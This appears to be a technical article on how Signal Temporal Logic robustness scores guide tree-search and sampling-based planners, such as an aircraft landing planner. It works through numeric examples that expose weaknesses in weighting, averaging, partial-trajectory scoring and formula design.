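In Aloor and colleagues' pseudocode, the scored trajectory includes the flight so far, but in their text it begins at the root of the current tree. When an aircraft is landing and has already flown the first leg, a trajectory that begins at the root no longer contains that leg, so the formula would require the aircraft to fly it again. Including the flight so far, as the pseudocode does, avoids this.

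### A worked selection

Suppose the search is at a state with 16 visits and two available actions, and c₁ is 1. The search has taken action A nine times and action B six times, and the remaining visit added the state to the tree. The other numbers are made up.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value Q | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prior P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prior bonus | 0.7 · 4/10 = 0.28 | 0.3 · 4/7 = 0.17 |
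| Score without the rule | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Average robustness H | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score with c₂ = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Score with c₂ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Pilots favour A, and it leads through busier airspace, but its simulated trajectories break the rule on average. Without the third term, A scores 0.31 higher than B. Each unit of c₂ lowers A's score by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.2, so B scores higher once c₂ exceeds 0.31/0.7, or about 0.44.

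This threshold falls as the search continues, because the prior bonuses shrink with further visits. If Q and H stay fixed, the scores eventually approach 0.6 − 0.5c₂ for A and 0.4 + 0.2c₂ for B, so B scores higher for any c₂ above about 0.29. With c₂ = 0.35, for example, the search selects A four more times before it first switches to B.

The score decides only where the next simulation goes. If time ran out now and this state were the root, the planner would still draw A with probability 9/15 (60%), whatever the value of c₂. The rule affects the flight only by changing which actions later simulations visit, so the planner must run enough of them to outweigh the early visits.

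### A heuristic that also works as a reward

Unlike the prior bonus, the robustness term does not fade as visits accumulate. Q and H are averages over the same simulations, with the same weights, so Q + c₂H is the average of v + c₂h. Aloor and colleagues' algorithm therefore behaves the same as plain search in which each new state is worth v + c₂h instead of v. They call H a heuristic, which is accurate in that it removes no option from the tree, but it also changes the search's objective, however long the search runs.

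An engineer who wanted the rule only to direct early exploration could divide the third term by 1 + N(s,a), as in the prior bonus. In the worked example, B would then overtake A only if c₂ exceeded about 3.9. Even then, the term would shrink with each visit to B, and the search would eventually return to A because of its higher value. The permanent term is better for a planner that should follow the rule, but c₂ then determines how much resemblance to pilots the planner gives up to follow it, and the engineer has to set that value.

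### Averages and untried actions

An average can be low even when one continuation is good. Suppose ten simulations pass through one action, and nine score −0.5 while one scores 0.5, so H is −0.4. If all ten simulations through a second action score −0.1, its H is −0.1. The third term therefore favours the second action, although only the first has a continuation that follows the rule. The aircraft can choose its own later manoeuvres, so the best score it can reach from a state is arguably more informative than the average over everything the search tried.

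A longer search partly corrects the average, because it concentrates on the better continuations. If 90 further simulations all took the good path, H for the first action would rise to 0.41. But a short search may not return to that action often enough. Averages make more sense when outcomes are uncertain, since a single good result may then be luck. In the aircraft planner's flight model, the same manoeuvre always leads to the same state, so this reason for averaging is weaker there.

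Untried actions start at H = 0, which is higher than the H of any action whose simulations break the rule on average. In the earlier example of plain search, the unvisited manoeuvre C scored 0.1, against 0.575 for A and 0.75 for B. If A and B both had an H of −0.5 and c₂ were 2, their scores would fall to about −0.43 and −0.25, and the search would try C next. This is useful because the search looks beyond pilots' usual manoeuvres when those break the rule.

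The starting value also has a drawback. An untried action outranks one that breaks the rule even slightly, so if every action in a state breaks the rule, the search spends time trying each one. An action that keeps the rule by a small margin outranks every untried action on this term, including any that would keep it by a larger margin.

The printed algorithm also computes its averages slightly wrong. It updates H to (N·H + h)/(1 + N), which is the correct average if N is the count before the present visit, but the pseudocode increments N first. H is therefore h/2 after one visit, and after n visits it is the sum of the results divided by n + 1. This is the same as adding one imaginary trajectory with a robustness of 0 to every action. Q has the same error.

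The error can change the ranking of actions. If one action has a single visit at −0.6 and another has nine visits averaging −0.4, the printed update gives −0.3 and −0.36, so the search prefers the worse action. Among actions that satisfy the rule, the bias instead favours those with many visits. The bias fades quickly, and after ten visits H is within 10% of the true average. The order of the lines may be wrong only in the pseudocode, because swapping them gives the ordinary average.

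### A weight of 4,000

Aloor and colleagues don't give values for c₁ and c₂ in the paper but refer readers to the code repository, where the defaults are c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4,000 and 50 "MCTS trees". Since the planner builds one tree per decision, the 50 most likely means simulations per tree.

These defaults make the rule dominate the search. If the values on the map lie between 0 and 1, the first two terms of the score can't add up to more than about √50, or 7.1, in 50 simulations. A difference in H of 7.1/4,000, or about 0.0018, therefore outweighs any difference in value and prior. That is less than two metres if the program measures distances in kilometres, or less than two millimetres if it uses metres. The result is close to a lexicographic order, in which the higher-priority criterion decides and the others only break ties.

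How the search then proceeds depends on whether any action keeps the rule. If one does so by a clear margin, the search tries actions roughly in the order of their priors until it reaches the first that keeps the rule. That action then scores far above all untried ones and receives every remaining simulation as long as its average stays positive. The planner will usually pick the compliant manoeuvre that most resembles human flying, which is sensible, but the search won't test whether another manoeuvre would have kept the rule by a wider margin.

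Suppose that all 30 primitives break the rule. Every tried action then scores below every untried one. The first simulation adds the root, and the next 30 try each primitive once. The remaining 19 try successors of the least bad primitives in the same way, so the tree never gets deeper than two manoeuvres, or 40 seconds of flight. At 90 knots, an aircraft covers one nautical mile in that time. Far from the runway, it can't fly all three legs of the pattern within a mile, so all 30 primitives will often break the rule for an aircraft on its way to land.

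The random draw makes this problem worse. Even if one primitive receives all 19 extra simulations, it ends with only 20 of the 49 visits. The other 29 primitives have one visit each, so the planner picks one of them with a probability of 59%. With 1,000 simulations, that probability could fall to about 3%. These calculations use the published pseudocode and defaults, but Aloor and colleagues may have used other settings in their own tests. The results suggest that anyone who reuses the method should check the number of simulations together with the weight, and consider flying the most visited primitive instead of drawing one at random.

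A c₂ weight of 4,000 would be moderate only if the robustness values of competing manoeuvres typically differed by a few ten-thousandths. The algorithm doesn't normalise robustness, so the effect of c₂ depends on the units. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies every distance margin by 1,000, which has the same effect as multiplying c₂ by 1,000. An engineer who replaces a distance rule with a speed rule has to choose c₂ again, even though the method needs no retraining.

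### Robustness as the only reward

*Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization* (He, Liu and Ji, 2024) uses tree search to arrange ready-made skills, with neither a prior nor a map. The only reward is the robustness of the resulting plan. This resembles the aircraft planner with a very large c₂, except that no demonstrations influence the order in which the search tries its options.

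A skill is a policy that drives a robot to one kind of goal. In He and colleagues' simulation, a small wheeled robot moves among eight zones in four colours and has four skills, one for reaching a zone of each colour. The skills had already been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each skill comes with a value function that uses the current sensor readings to estimate the expected reward. With these rewards and no discount for delay, the expected reward under the best policy equals the probability of reaching the goal.

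He and colleagues describe the robot's situation using only these four values. A small neural network, trained on 10,000 recorded transitions, predicts how the values change if the robot runs a given skill for 100 time steps. The predicates in the formula are inequalities on the values, so nobody has to measure each zone's position or write a predicate for it, and the method can plan directly from the robot's sensors.

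The search selects branches by their average reward plus an exploration bonus. When it adds a new branch, it completes the plan with randomly chosen skills, computes the robustness of the whole predicted sequence and passes the result up the tree. The robot carries out the start of the plan and searches again every two steps. This search always scores a full plan, whereas the aircraft planner scores a path that stops at the newest state. But the score depends partly on randomly chosen skills that the robot would never choose itself.

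When the search ends, it picks the skill with the highest total reward rather than the highest average or the most visits. This is risky when robustness is negative. A skill with 20 visits averaging −0.1 has a total of −2, while one with 2 visits averaging −0.5 has a total of −1, so the published rule picks the second even though its average is five times worse.

He and colleagues tested the method on 100 random formulas for each of three kinds of task: reaching some zones while avoiding others, visiting zones in a fixed order, and reaching a zone and staying there. According to the predicted values, at least 75% of the plans satisfied their formula in every group. When the researchers measured actual distances in the simulator, the share fell below 75% for ordered visits but not for the other two kinds of task. The robot sometimes turned to the next zone before reaching the current one because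 this improved the predicted robustness. The skills also did not always bring the robot close enough to its target.

This result is relevant to the aircraft planner because the landing formula also requires ordered visits. A search can only improve the score it computes. Both methods compute that score from a model's predictions, so the search may find plans that appear to follow the rules in the model but break them in practice.

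### Randomly grown trees

Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) doesn't need a short list of actions at every state. The planner picks a random point in the space of possible states, finds nearby states in the tree, steers from one of them towards the point and adds the state it reaches. After many rounds, the tree covers much of the space. The variant RRT* also rewires the tree. When a new state offers a better route to an existing one, the planner reconnects the existing state through it.

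*Sampling-based synthesis of maximally-satisfying controllers for temporal logic specifications* (Vasile, Raman and Karaman, 2017) uses the STL formula to influence all these steps. First, the planner draws a random time and works out which predicates can still affect the result at that time. It then draws the random point from the region where those predicates hold. If two of these predicates cannot both hold, it drops one at random. Suppose a car has 18 seconds to reach one square and must stay out of another for the first 6 seconds. If the random time is 12 seconds, only the goal matters, so the random point always lies in the goal square.

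The formula also affects the steering. For each predicate, the planner computes the direction of motion that increases its margin. When two parts of the formula give conflicting directions, the planner normally follows the part with the lower robustness, but makes a weighted random choice if the ranking is unclear. The car then aims for a weighted average of the point this direction leads to and the random point, where the weight on the first is a random number λ between 0 and 1. If the direction leads to position 4, the random point is at position 10 and λ is 0.25, the target is 0.25 · 4 + 0.75 · 10 = 8.5.

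Each state in the tree carries a lower and an upper bound on the robustness that the complete trajectory can still reach. The planner discards a new branch if its upper bound is negative, because the branch is certain to violate the formula. It rewires a state only if the new route does not reduce the lower bound. The pruning is stricter than in Aloor and colleagues' search, which only gives a lower score to a branch that can no longer satisfy the formula.

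In the first of two examples that Vasile and colleagues report, the planner controls the acceleration of a point moving along a line. The point must move slowly at first, cross a middle zone quickly, and arrive in a target zone almost at rest within 10 seconds. The planner ran 500 rounds in 7.8 seconds and found a trajectory with a robustness of 0.005. Robustness cannot exceed 0.2 here, because the arrival speed must be within 0.2 of zero. The trajectory satisfied the formula with hardly any margin, and it had stopped improving by round 200.

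In the second example, the car with the two squares, the robustness was 0.421. The goal square is one unit wide, so no trajectory could score more than 0.5. This near-optimal result took 1,600 rounds and about 400 seconds on a laptop. Vasile and colleagues wrote their program in Python, and a faster language would help, but 400 seconds is too long for a planner that has to choose a new manoeuvre every 20 seconds. Two examples are also too few to show how often the method finds a good margin.

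Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RRT$^\eta$*, attribute part of the difficulty to the minimum used to compute robustness. A small change in the trajectory can make a different moment or rule the worst one, so the guidance shifts abruptly. They replace exact robustness with arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, and the planner rewires its tree to increase it.

They also have the planner take a weighted sum of the directions for the two parts of a formula, rather than follow one and ignore the other. For each part, the planner converts the midpoint of the robustness bounds into a fulfilment level f between 0 and 1. The published weights for "and" are proportional to 1/f³, apart from a small random term. If one rule has a fulfilment level of 0.25 and another has 0.75, the ratio of their weights is 27 to 1, so the first rule determines about 96% of the direction. For "or", the weights are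 proportional to f itself, so in the same example the part that is closer to holding gets 75% of the weight. If the directions are at right angles, the planner simply adds them, because progress on one doesn't hinder the other.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the planner on a point robot, a wheeled robot and a seven-joint robot arm. They report higher robustness and smoother exploration than with planners that use the minimum, particularly in tasks with several constraints. Such a comparison has to use the same measure for both planners, because the average usually gives a higher number than the minimum for the same trajectory. An engineer could also use the arithmetic-geometric mean in Aloor and colleagues' search by changing only the function that computes h.

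These random trees do not use a learned planner, so the trajectories they find satisfy the formula but need not resemble the way pilots or drivers behave. This is not a problem when the formula covers everything that matters. At an airport, however, other pilots expect an aircraft to turn and descend in familiar ways that no formula fully describes, and the prior in Monte Carlo tree search is a convenient way to include that knowledge.

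### Searching for violations

Tree search and robustness can also be combined to look for failures, a task called falsification. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) used a tree search guided toward low robustness.

One of their test systems is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, controlled by throttle and brake. They divide the test drive into five periods. For each period, the tree search picks one of three equal throttle ranges and one of five equal brake ranges, which gives 15 options. Hill climbing then adjusts the exact inputs within the chosen ranges, step by step, to lower the robustness. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the value of the new branch.

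Two features of this search address problems in the aircraft planner. It passes the minimum up the tree instead of the average, so each branch carries the best result found in it so far, from the tester's point of view. It also normalises. The selection score is

1 − R/R_max + c · √(2 ln N / n)

where R is the lowest robustness found in the branch, R_max is the largest such value in the tree, N is the number of visits to the present state and n is the number of visits to the branch. R cannot be negative here, because the search stops as soon as it finds a violation. The first part therefore always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the units of the formula, and c keeps roughly the same meaning from one rule to the next.

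The table shows in how many of ten trials each method broke each of two rules. The first rule is "for 29 seconds the speed stays below 100, or in the following second it stays above 65". To break it, the car has to go fast and then brake hard. The second rule forbids a sudden drop from high to low engine revolutions. Breach, the falsification tool mentioned earlier, uses only hill climbing here.

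| Hill-climbing method | Speed rule, Breach | Speed rule, with tree search | Engine rule, Breach | Engine rule, with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Nelder-Mead variant | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Both rules contain an "or", so the exact robustness reflects only the larger of two values, one for each half of the rule. Getting closer to breaking the other half doesn't change the score that hill climbing uses. The tree search makes hill climbing try different combinations of throttle and brake over time, and some of these break both halves. It found them by exploring at most 40 of more than 800,000 possible branches. With CMA-ES, its successful trials on the speed rule were slower, taking 787 seconds on average compared with 209 for Breach.

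Robustness was not always a good guide. A third rule required that a fuel controller's air-fuel mixture not stay more than 1% off its reference for four seconds. Random inputs broke this rule in all ten trials. Breach broke it in zero to six trials, depending on the hill-climbing method, and the tree search in the table broke it in two to eight. Small differences mean little with ten trials each, but a method that uses robustness should at least match one that ignores it. Adding the tree search to each hill-climbing method closed part of the gap with random inputs.

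Zhang and colleagues also varied the exploration constant c on the speed rule. With c = 0.02, the three hill-climbing methods succeeded in 6, 0 and 1 of ten trials. With c = 0.2 they succeeded in 7, 4 and 8, and larger values made little further difference. A search that follows robustness too closely repeats its early choices and misses solutions elsewhere. Aloor and colleagues' defaults strongly favour robustness over exploration, since dividing their whole score by 4,000 leaves an exploration weight of 0.00025. That weight isn't directly comparable with Zhang's c, because the aircraft planner doesn't normalise robustness and its exploration bonus has a different form. Dividing H by its largest absolute value in the tree would keep the robustness term between −1 and 1 for every formula, so an engineer could choose c₂ without knowing the units.

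## Scoring trajectories that are not yet complete

A tree search scores a branch as soon as it adds a new state, but an STL formula describes a whole trajectory. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Aksaray, Jones and colleagues call the length of trajectory that a formula needs its horizon. One of their formulas requires that, at every moment of the first seven minutes, the vehicle visit regions A and B within the next three minutes. Its horizon is ten minutes, so a six-minute trajectory has no robustness value under it. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes how monitors that check a system while it runs can return a third verdict, "unknown", in such cases. A search can't rank branches by "unknown", so the aircraft planner scores each path as though the flight ended at its newest state.

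### Short branches and long branches

The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin so far, which starts high and can only fall as the path grows. For an "eventually" rule, it is the largest margin so far, which starts low and can only rise.

Suppose two actions lead to identical flights, and the search has tried the first action once and the second four times, going one manoeuvre deeper each time. Under an "always" rule with margins of 6, 4, 3 and 2 after successive manoeuvres, the average robustness H is 6 for the first action and 3.75 for the second. Under the rule "eventually reach the goal", with the goal 4, 3, 2 and 1 km away after successive manoeuvres, H is −4 for the first action and −2.5 for the second. The "always" rule therefore steers the search towards actions it has barely explored, and the "eventually" rule steers it back to those it has explored most, even when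 the actions are equally good.

One remedy is to extend every path to the same length before scoring it, as He and colleagues do with randomly chosen skills. Another is to compute what the unfinished path can still achieve.

### Lower and upper bounds on the final robustness

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues score an unfinished trajectory with a robust satisfaction interval instead of a single number (*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, 2015). The interval runs from the lowest to the highest final robustness that any continuation could produce.

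The computation follows the usual recursive definition but carries a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. At past moments, both bounds equal the predicate's margin. At future moments, they are the smallest and largest values the margin could take. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the lower bounds and the minimum of the upper bounds, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum of each. "Not" negates both bounds and swaps them.

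A car must always stay at or below 50 km/h and must eventually pass a mark on the road. Its trajectory has four readings, two seconds apart. Its speed can range from 0 to 80 km/h, so the speed margin ranges from −30 to 50 km/h. The road runs from 100 metres before the mark to 40 metres beyond it.

| Reading | Speed | Metres past the mark | "Always" interval | "Eventually" interval | Both rules | Plain score so far |
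|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | −60 | −30 to 6 | −60 to 40 | −60 to 6 | −60 |
| 2 | 47 | −35 | −30 to 3 | −35 to 40 | −35 to 3 | −35 |
| 3 | 49 | −8 | −30 to 1 | −8 to 40 | −30 to 1 | −8 |
| 4 | 46 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The plain score so far is the upper end of the interval for "always", which is the best result still possible, and the lower end for "eventually", which is a result the car has already secured. This is why the plain score treats the two kinds of rule so differently. For both rules together, it can fall between the two ends, as at the third reading, where it is −8 and the interval runs from −30 to 1.

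A search can discard a branch when the upper end is negative. If the third speed had been 53 km/h, the upper end would have dropped to −3, and every continuation would have violated the rule. Vasile and colleagues prune their random trees in this way. If the lower end is positive, every continuation satisfies the rule, so the search can rank them by value and prior alone. Deshmukh and colleagues stop a simulation early once the upper end is negative or the lower end is positive. In most of their experiments, on car models and on an automatic grading system for an online course, this saved 10–20% of the simulation time and added less than 1% in overhead.

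The interval is less useful for ranking branches that are still undecided. The upper end of "eventually" stays at 40 until the last reading, however far the car has come, and the lower end of "always" stays at −30. The midpoint uses both ends of the interval, but it depends on the assumed range. If the car could reach 130 km/h, the lower end of "always" would be −80, and every midpoint before the last reading would fall by 25.

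A planner can narrow the range by using its vehicle model, which Deshmukh and colleagues' definition leaves out. If the car can gain at most 5 km/h between readings, the fourth reading can't exceed 54 km/h, and the lower end of the range for "always" after the third reading rises from −30 to −4.

The recursion from Deshmukh and colleagues can give a wider range than the true range of possible results because it treats each predicate separately, although they state that its range is exact. For a future reading under the rule "at most 50 or at least 50", the recursion gives −30 to 50. The true range is 0 to 50, since one half of the rule always holds. The computed range always contains the true one, so a search that prunes by it never discards a branch that could still satisfy the formula. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the same method to a newer variant of STL.

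### Two paths to the same state

Robustness also depends on how a vehicle reached its present state. If the rule is to visit region 1 before region 2, an aircraft that has already visited region 1 should go on to region 2, but another aircraft at the same position and heading may still have to visit region 1. This rule violates the Markov property, which standard methods for planning and reinforcement learning assume. Under that property, the present state contains everything relevant to the next state and the reward.

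In the following made-up case, the search reaches one state by two paths and stores a single average for each action.

| | Go straight to region 2 | Go to region 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness if the path has visited region 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Robustness if it has not | −30 | 5 |
| Average, half the simulations on each path | −5 | 5 |
| Average, three quarters on the first path | 7.5 | 5 |

If both paths have the same number of simulations, both aircraft go to region 1 under the average, although one has already been there. If three quarters of the simulations are on the first path, both go straight to region 2, and the second aircraft breaks the rule.

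Aloor and colleagues store H for each pair of state and action, so their search can average robustness values from different paths to the same state. An aircraft that climbs in one left turn and descends in the next ends in the same state as one that descends first and then climbs. Halfway through, the two are about 330 feet apart in altitude, and perhaps only one is inside region 1. Each simulation's robustness is correct for its own path, but the average mixes them. How often this happens depends on how closely two states must match before the program treats them as one. A tree that gives every sequence of manoeuvres its own node avoids the problem but explores some states twice.

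Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. This works if the total is a sum of rewards, but robustness is a minimum or maximum over the whole path. Aksaray and colleagues also point out that the best action can depend on the time left. A robot just outside its goal region has to enter immediately if one step remains, but at the start it has time for a detour. Tree search doesn't need the total to be a sum of rewards because it passes the result of the whole path back to the root.

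### Keeping the past in the state

Aksaray and colleagues restore the Markov property by redefining the state as the last few positions instead of the present one. The number of positions depends on the horizon of the part of the formula inside the outermost operator. In their second test, a robot on a grid of 16 cells had to visit each of two regions within every two-step window. Three positions are enough to check a window, so each state is a sequence of three positions, and the grid allows 676 such sequences.

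The number of possible histories grows quickly with window length. With nine-step windows, the state would need ten positions, and the same grid would allow about 480 million histories. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that time robustness needs an even longer history, because the program has to check shifted versions of the path.

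Aksaray and colleagues compared two policies on this task over 500 runs each. The policy that learned from robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs, compared with 73.2% for the one that learned only from whether the formula held. They explain that robustness gives partial credit for near misses, while with the yes-or-no signal the learner searches at random until it first succeeds.

To turn the maximum in "eventually" into a sum, the method rewards each moment with e^(βr), where r is the robustness of the inner formula and β is 50 in the tests. The proof that this loses little assumes that maximising the expected value of a quantity also maximises the expected value of its logarithm. That is true when each policy has only one possible outcome, but not when outcomes are random. A 10% chance of a robustness of 1.5 gives an expected reward of 0.1 · e^75, about seven billion times the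 e^50 from a certain robustness of 1. Training may therefore favour a policy with a small chance of high robustness over one with a slightly lower but certain robustness.

### Tracking progress through the formula

Most of a stored history is irrelevant to the rule, so *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) replaces it with flags that record only the information needed to evaluate the formula. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) uses counters. For "visit region A within nine steps", the counter is set to 10 whenever the robot is in the region and drops by 1 at each step outside it. The rule holds as long as the counter is above zero. With two such counters and a three-valued flag for the overall result, the 16-cell grid needs at most 5,808 states instead of 480 million.

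The counters record whether each part holds but not by how much, so they don't provide the partial credit that helped Aksaray and colleagues' learner. Kalagarla and colleagues also allow only two layers of temporal operators, but the landing formula has four.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends the idea to all of STL. Its method translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose locations mark how much of the formula the vehicle has completed. For "reach target 1, then target 2", the locations are "neither reached", "target 1 reached" and "both reached". Clocks track deadlines. Under the rule "after each visit to a target, return to the centre within 30 steps", each visit starts a clock, which the program adds to a memory list. The learner receives this list along with the vehicle's state, so it doesn't need the rest of the path.

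The automaton also determines the reward, which is positive only in its accepting locations, where the formula counts as satisfied. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes expected total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. To preserve some information about margins, they treat each predicate as uncertain near its boundary. In one example, a reading 0.1 inside a region counts as 60% inside.

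The tests used five simulated control tasks, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. In the easier version, a position signal had to rise above 3, then fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The harder version added the 30-step return to the centre. The comparison policies learned from robustness and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 readings or used a neural network with its own memory. On the easier rule, the new method quickly reached full satisfaction and beat the comparison policies in every environment except one robot arm, where the comparison policies were competitive. On the harder rule, the comparison policies performed substantially worse than before, while the new method stayed at or near the optimum.

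The comparison changes both the memory and the reward, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The memory list also has a maximum length, which was 50 entries in the tests. When the list is full, the program discards any new entry and counts it as a failure.

The sequence automaton tracks a vehicle's progress but gives no reward for reaching target 1 until the vehicle also reaches target 2. *TGPO* (2025) describes the lack of frequent, stage-by-stage reward as the main obstacle to learning STL tasks. A formula such as "eventually A and eventually B" allows the visits in either order, so there is no fixed list of stages to reward.

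### What the landing formula rewards

The landing formula does fix the order of its stages:

◇(r₁ ∧ ◇(r₂ ∧ ◇□r₃))

Its robustness on an unfinished path reduces to a short calculation. The innermost part, ◇□r₃, asks for a moment after which the aircraft stays in region 3. Every stretch that runs to the end of the path includes the last sample, and the stretch consisting of that sample alone has exactly its margin. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the value of "eventually always" is therefore the margin at the last sample. They also show that "eventually region 1, then eventually region 2" needs only two stored numbers, which the program updates at each sample:

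- M is the best margin for region 1 so far.
- T is the largest value so far of min(M, present margin for region 2).

Combining the two results gives

robustness = min(T, present margin for region 3)

Before the aircraft reaches region 1, M is negative. T can't exceed M, so the robustness is negative too, even if the aircraft has already entered region 2 or region 3.

The table shows an aircraft that arrives from the south, crosses the final approach path, joins the first leg on the north side and flies the pattern correctly. The layout is made up and ignores altitude. All numbers are in kilometres, and the program samples only these six points.

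| Point | Region 1 margin | Region 2 margin | Region 3 margin | M | T | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South of the airport | −6.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Crossing region 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| In region 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Turning towards region 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| In region 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
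| In region 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Far from the airport, the score is useful because it rises as the aircraft approaches. It then stays at −1.5 from the second point to the fourth, although the aircraft completes the first leg and gets a kilometre closer to the second leg. T improves at the fourth point, but the distance to region 3 masks this. These points span 4 km, which takes more than four 20-second manoeuvres at 90 knots, so a search that looks only two or three manoeuvres ahead gets no guidance from the formula there. An aircraft that stayed in region 3 would also score −1.5, so the choice between the two trajectories depends on the prior and the traffic map.

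Deshmukh and colleagues' interval does not help with this formula. Without a time limit, the aircraft can always fly the whole pattern later, so the upper end never falls below 0.5, the largest margin these regions allow. The aircraft can also leave region 3 again, so the lower end stays far below zero. A deadline would make the upper end informative. The default limit in Aloor and colleagues' code is 30 manoeuvres, or ten minutes of flight. An aircraft 5 km from region 1 with three manoeuvres left can cover only 2.8 km, so a planner that took speed into account could discard that branch.

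Aloor and colleagues' code may contain time limits that the printed formula lacks. They compute robustness with RTAMT, a software library for monitoring STL. According to *RTAMT*, the VALU3S research project's description of the library, its online monitors accept only formulas with bounded time intervals. So the code must either add such intervals or use the library's offline evaluation.

An engineer could instead score progress by counting the completed legs and subtracting a tenth of the distance in kilometres to the next region. At the six points, this gives −0.65, −0.15, 0.85, 0.95, 1.95 and 3, so every step in the right direction raises the score. The sign of the score no longer indicates whether the flight satisfies the formula, so the planner would still have to check the finished trajectory with exact robustness.

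### Legs flown before the last replanning

The aircraft planner builds a new tree after every manoeuvre, so a path scored from the root lacks the legs already flown. The landing example shows how much the missing legs matter.

At the fifth point in the table, the aircraft has completed region 1 and is in region 2. If the score includes the path already flown, M and T are both 0.5, and flying on to region 3 gives a robustness of 0.5. If scoring starts afresh, M is −1.5, the current margin for region 1. Flying on to region 3 then gives −1.5, so a correct landing counts as a violation. To earn a positive score, the aircraft would have to return to region 1 and fly the pattern again. Replanning after that leg would drop it from the score too, so a search that followed the formula closely could keep the aircraft circling.

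The documentation for Aloor and colleagues' code does not specify whether the program includes the flown path when scoring a trajectory, as their pseudocode does, or starts at the root of the search tree. Anyone who reuses the code should check this before trusting its landing scores.

The planner can account for the legs already flown with almost no overhead. When it builds a new tree, it can carry over M and T instead of the whole path, because for this formula these two numbers and the aircraft's current position determine how any continuation will score. Storing M and T with each state in the tree would also prevent the search from averaging paths that have completed different legs.

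## What the search guarantees and what it does not

This kind of search does not guarantee that the vehicle it steers obeys its rules. Robustness is sound, so a trajectory with a positive value satisfies the formula, but the search only favours trajectories with high robustness and may return one whose value is not positive. Aloor and colleagues write that their method biases the search towards compliance "but provides no guarantees", and they leave such guarantees to future work.

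The conclusion holds only if five further statements are true:

1. The formula expresses the rule that the engineer meant.
2. Some sequence of the available manoeuvres satisfies the formula.
3. The search finds such a sequence in the time it has.
4. The planner chooses the manoeuvres of that sequence, one decision after another.
5. The vehicle and its surroundings behave as they did in the simulation.

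Soundness does not help with any of these, because it only relates a number to a formula on a given trajectory.

### From the rule to the formula

Manas and colleagues describe a team that formalised the German requirement of a "sufficient distance" with the help of legal experts and court decisions. One source for the number was a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. At that speed, a two-second gap is 56 metres and a three-second gap is 83 metres, so a car following at 60 metres satisfies the first two versions of the rule and violates the third. For speed limits, another group allowed a 5% tolerance to match police enforcement, so a car at 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone has positive robustness.

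Exceptions are harder to write down. In one framework that Manas and colleagues describe, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows crossing to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". An engineer then has to define "stalled" and "caution". Most research covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals, so a planner that satisfies all its formulas may still break a rule nobody has formalised.

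The landing formula also omits parts of the landing procedure. On the downwind leg, the first of the three legs, a pilot flies opposite to the landing direction at 1,000 feet above the ground. The formula requires only that the aircraft occupy the region for that leg. If the region is defined by position alone, an aircraft that flies through it in the wrong direction, towards oncoming traffic, still fully satisfies this part of the formula. The take-off formula is even weaker because it requires only that the aircraft eventually reach its goal region.

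Reading the formula more carefully may not reveal such gaps. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed STL constraints to 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, and asked whether the constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple grid game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve what they saw, so they did worse on invalid specifications, which are the ones a reviewer needs to find, than on valid ones. Results might differ for airport rules or for people who have practiced with one type of formula, but the study undermines the common assumption that engineers can verify a rule because it is written in logic.

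A set of formulas can also contradict itself. If one rule requires at least 40 km/h on a stretch of road and another allows at most 30 km/h near a school on that stretch, every trajectory past the school has negative robustness. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient validation of a set of STL requirements, which includes checking for such conflicts, as an important open problem. It also notes that language models can help translate requirements into STL but make errors, so a person has to supervise them.

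One remedy is to have legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English that a program translates into logic in a fixed way. Manas and colleagues regard this as safer than letting a language model interpret the law. Another remedy is to test the formula on examples. A flight instructor could label fifty recorded landings as correct or incorrect, and the engineer could compare each label with the sign of that landing's robustness. Adding a few landings flown in the wrong direction would expose the gap in the landing formula.

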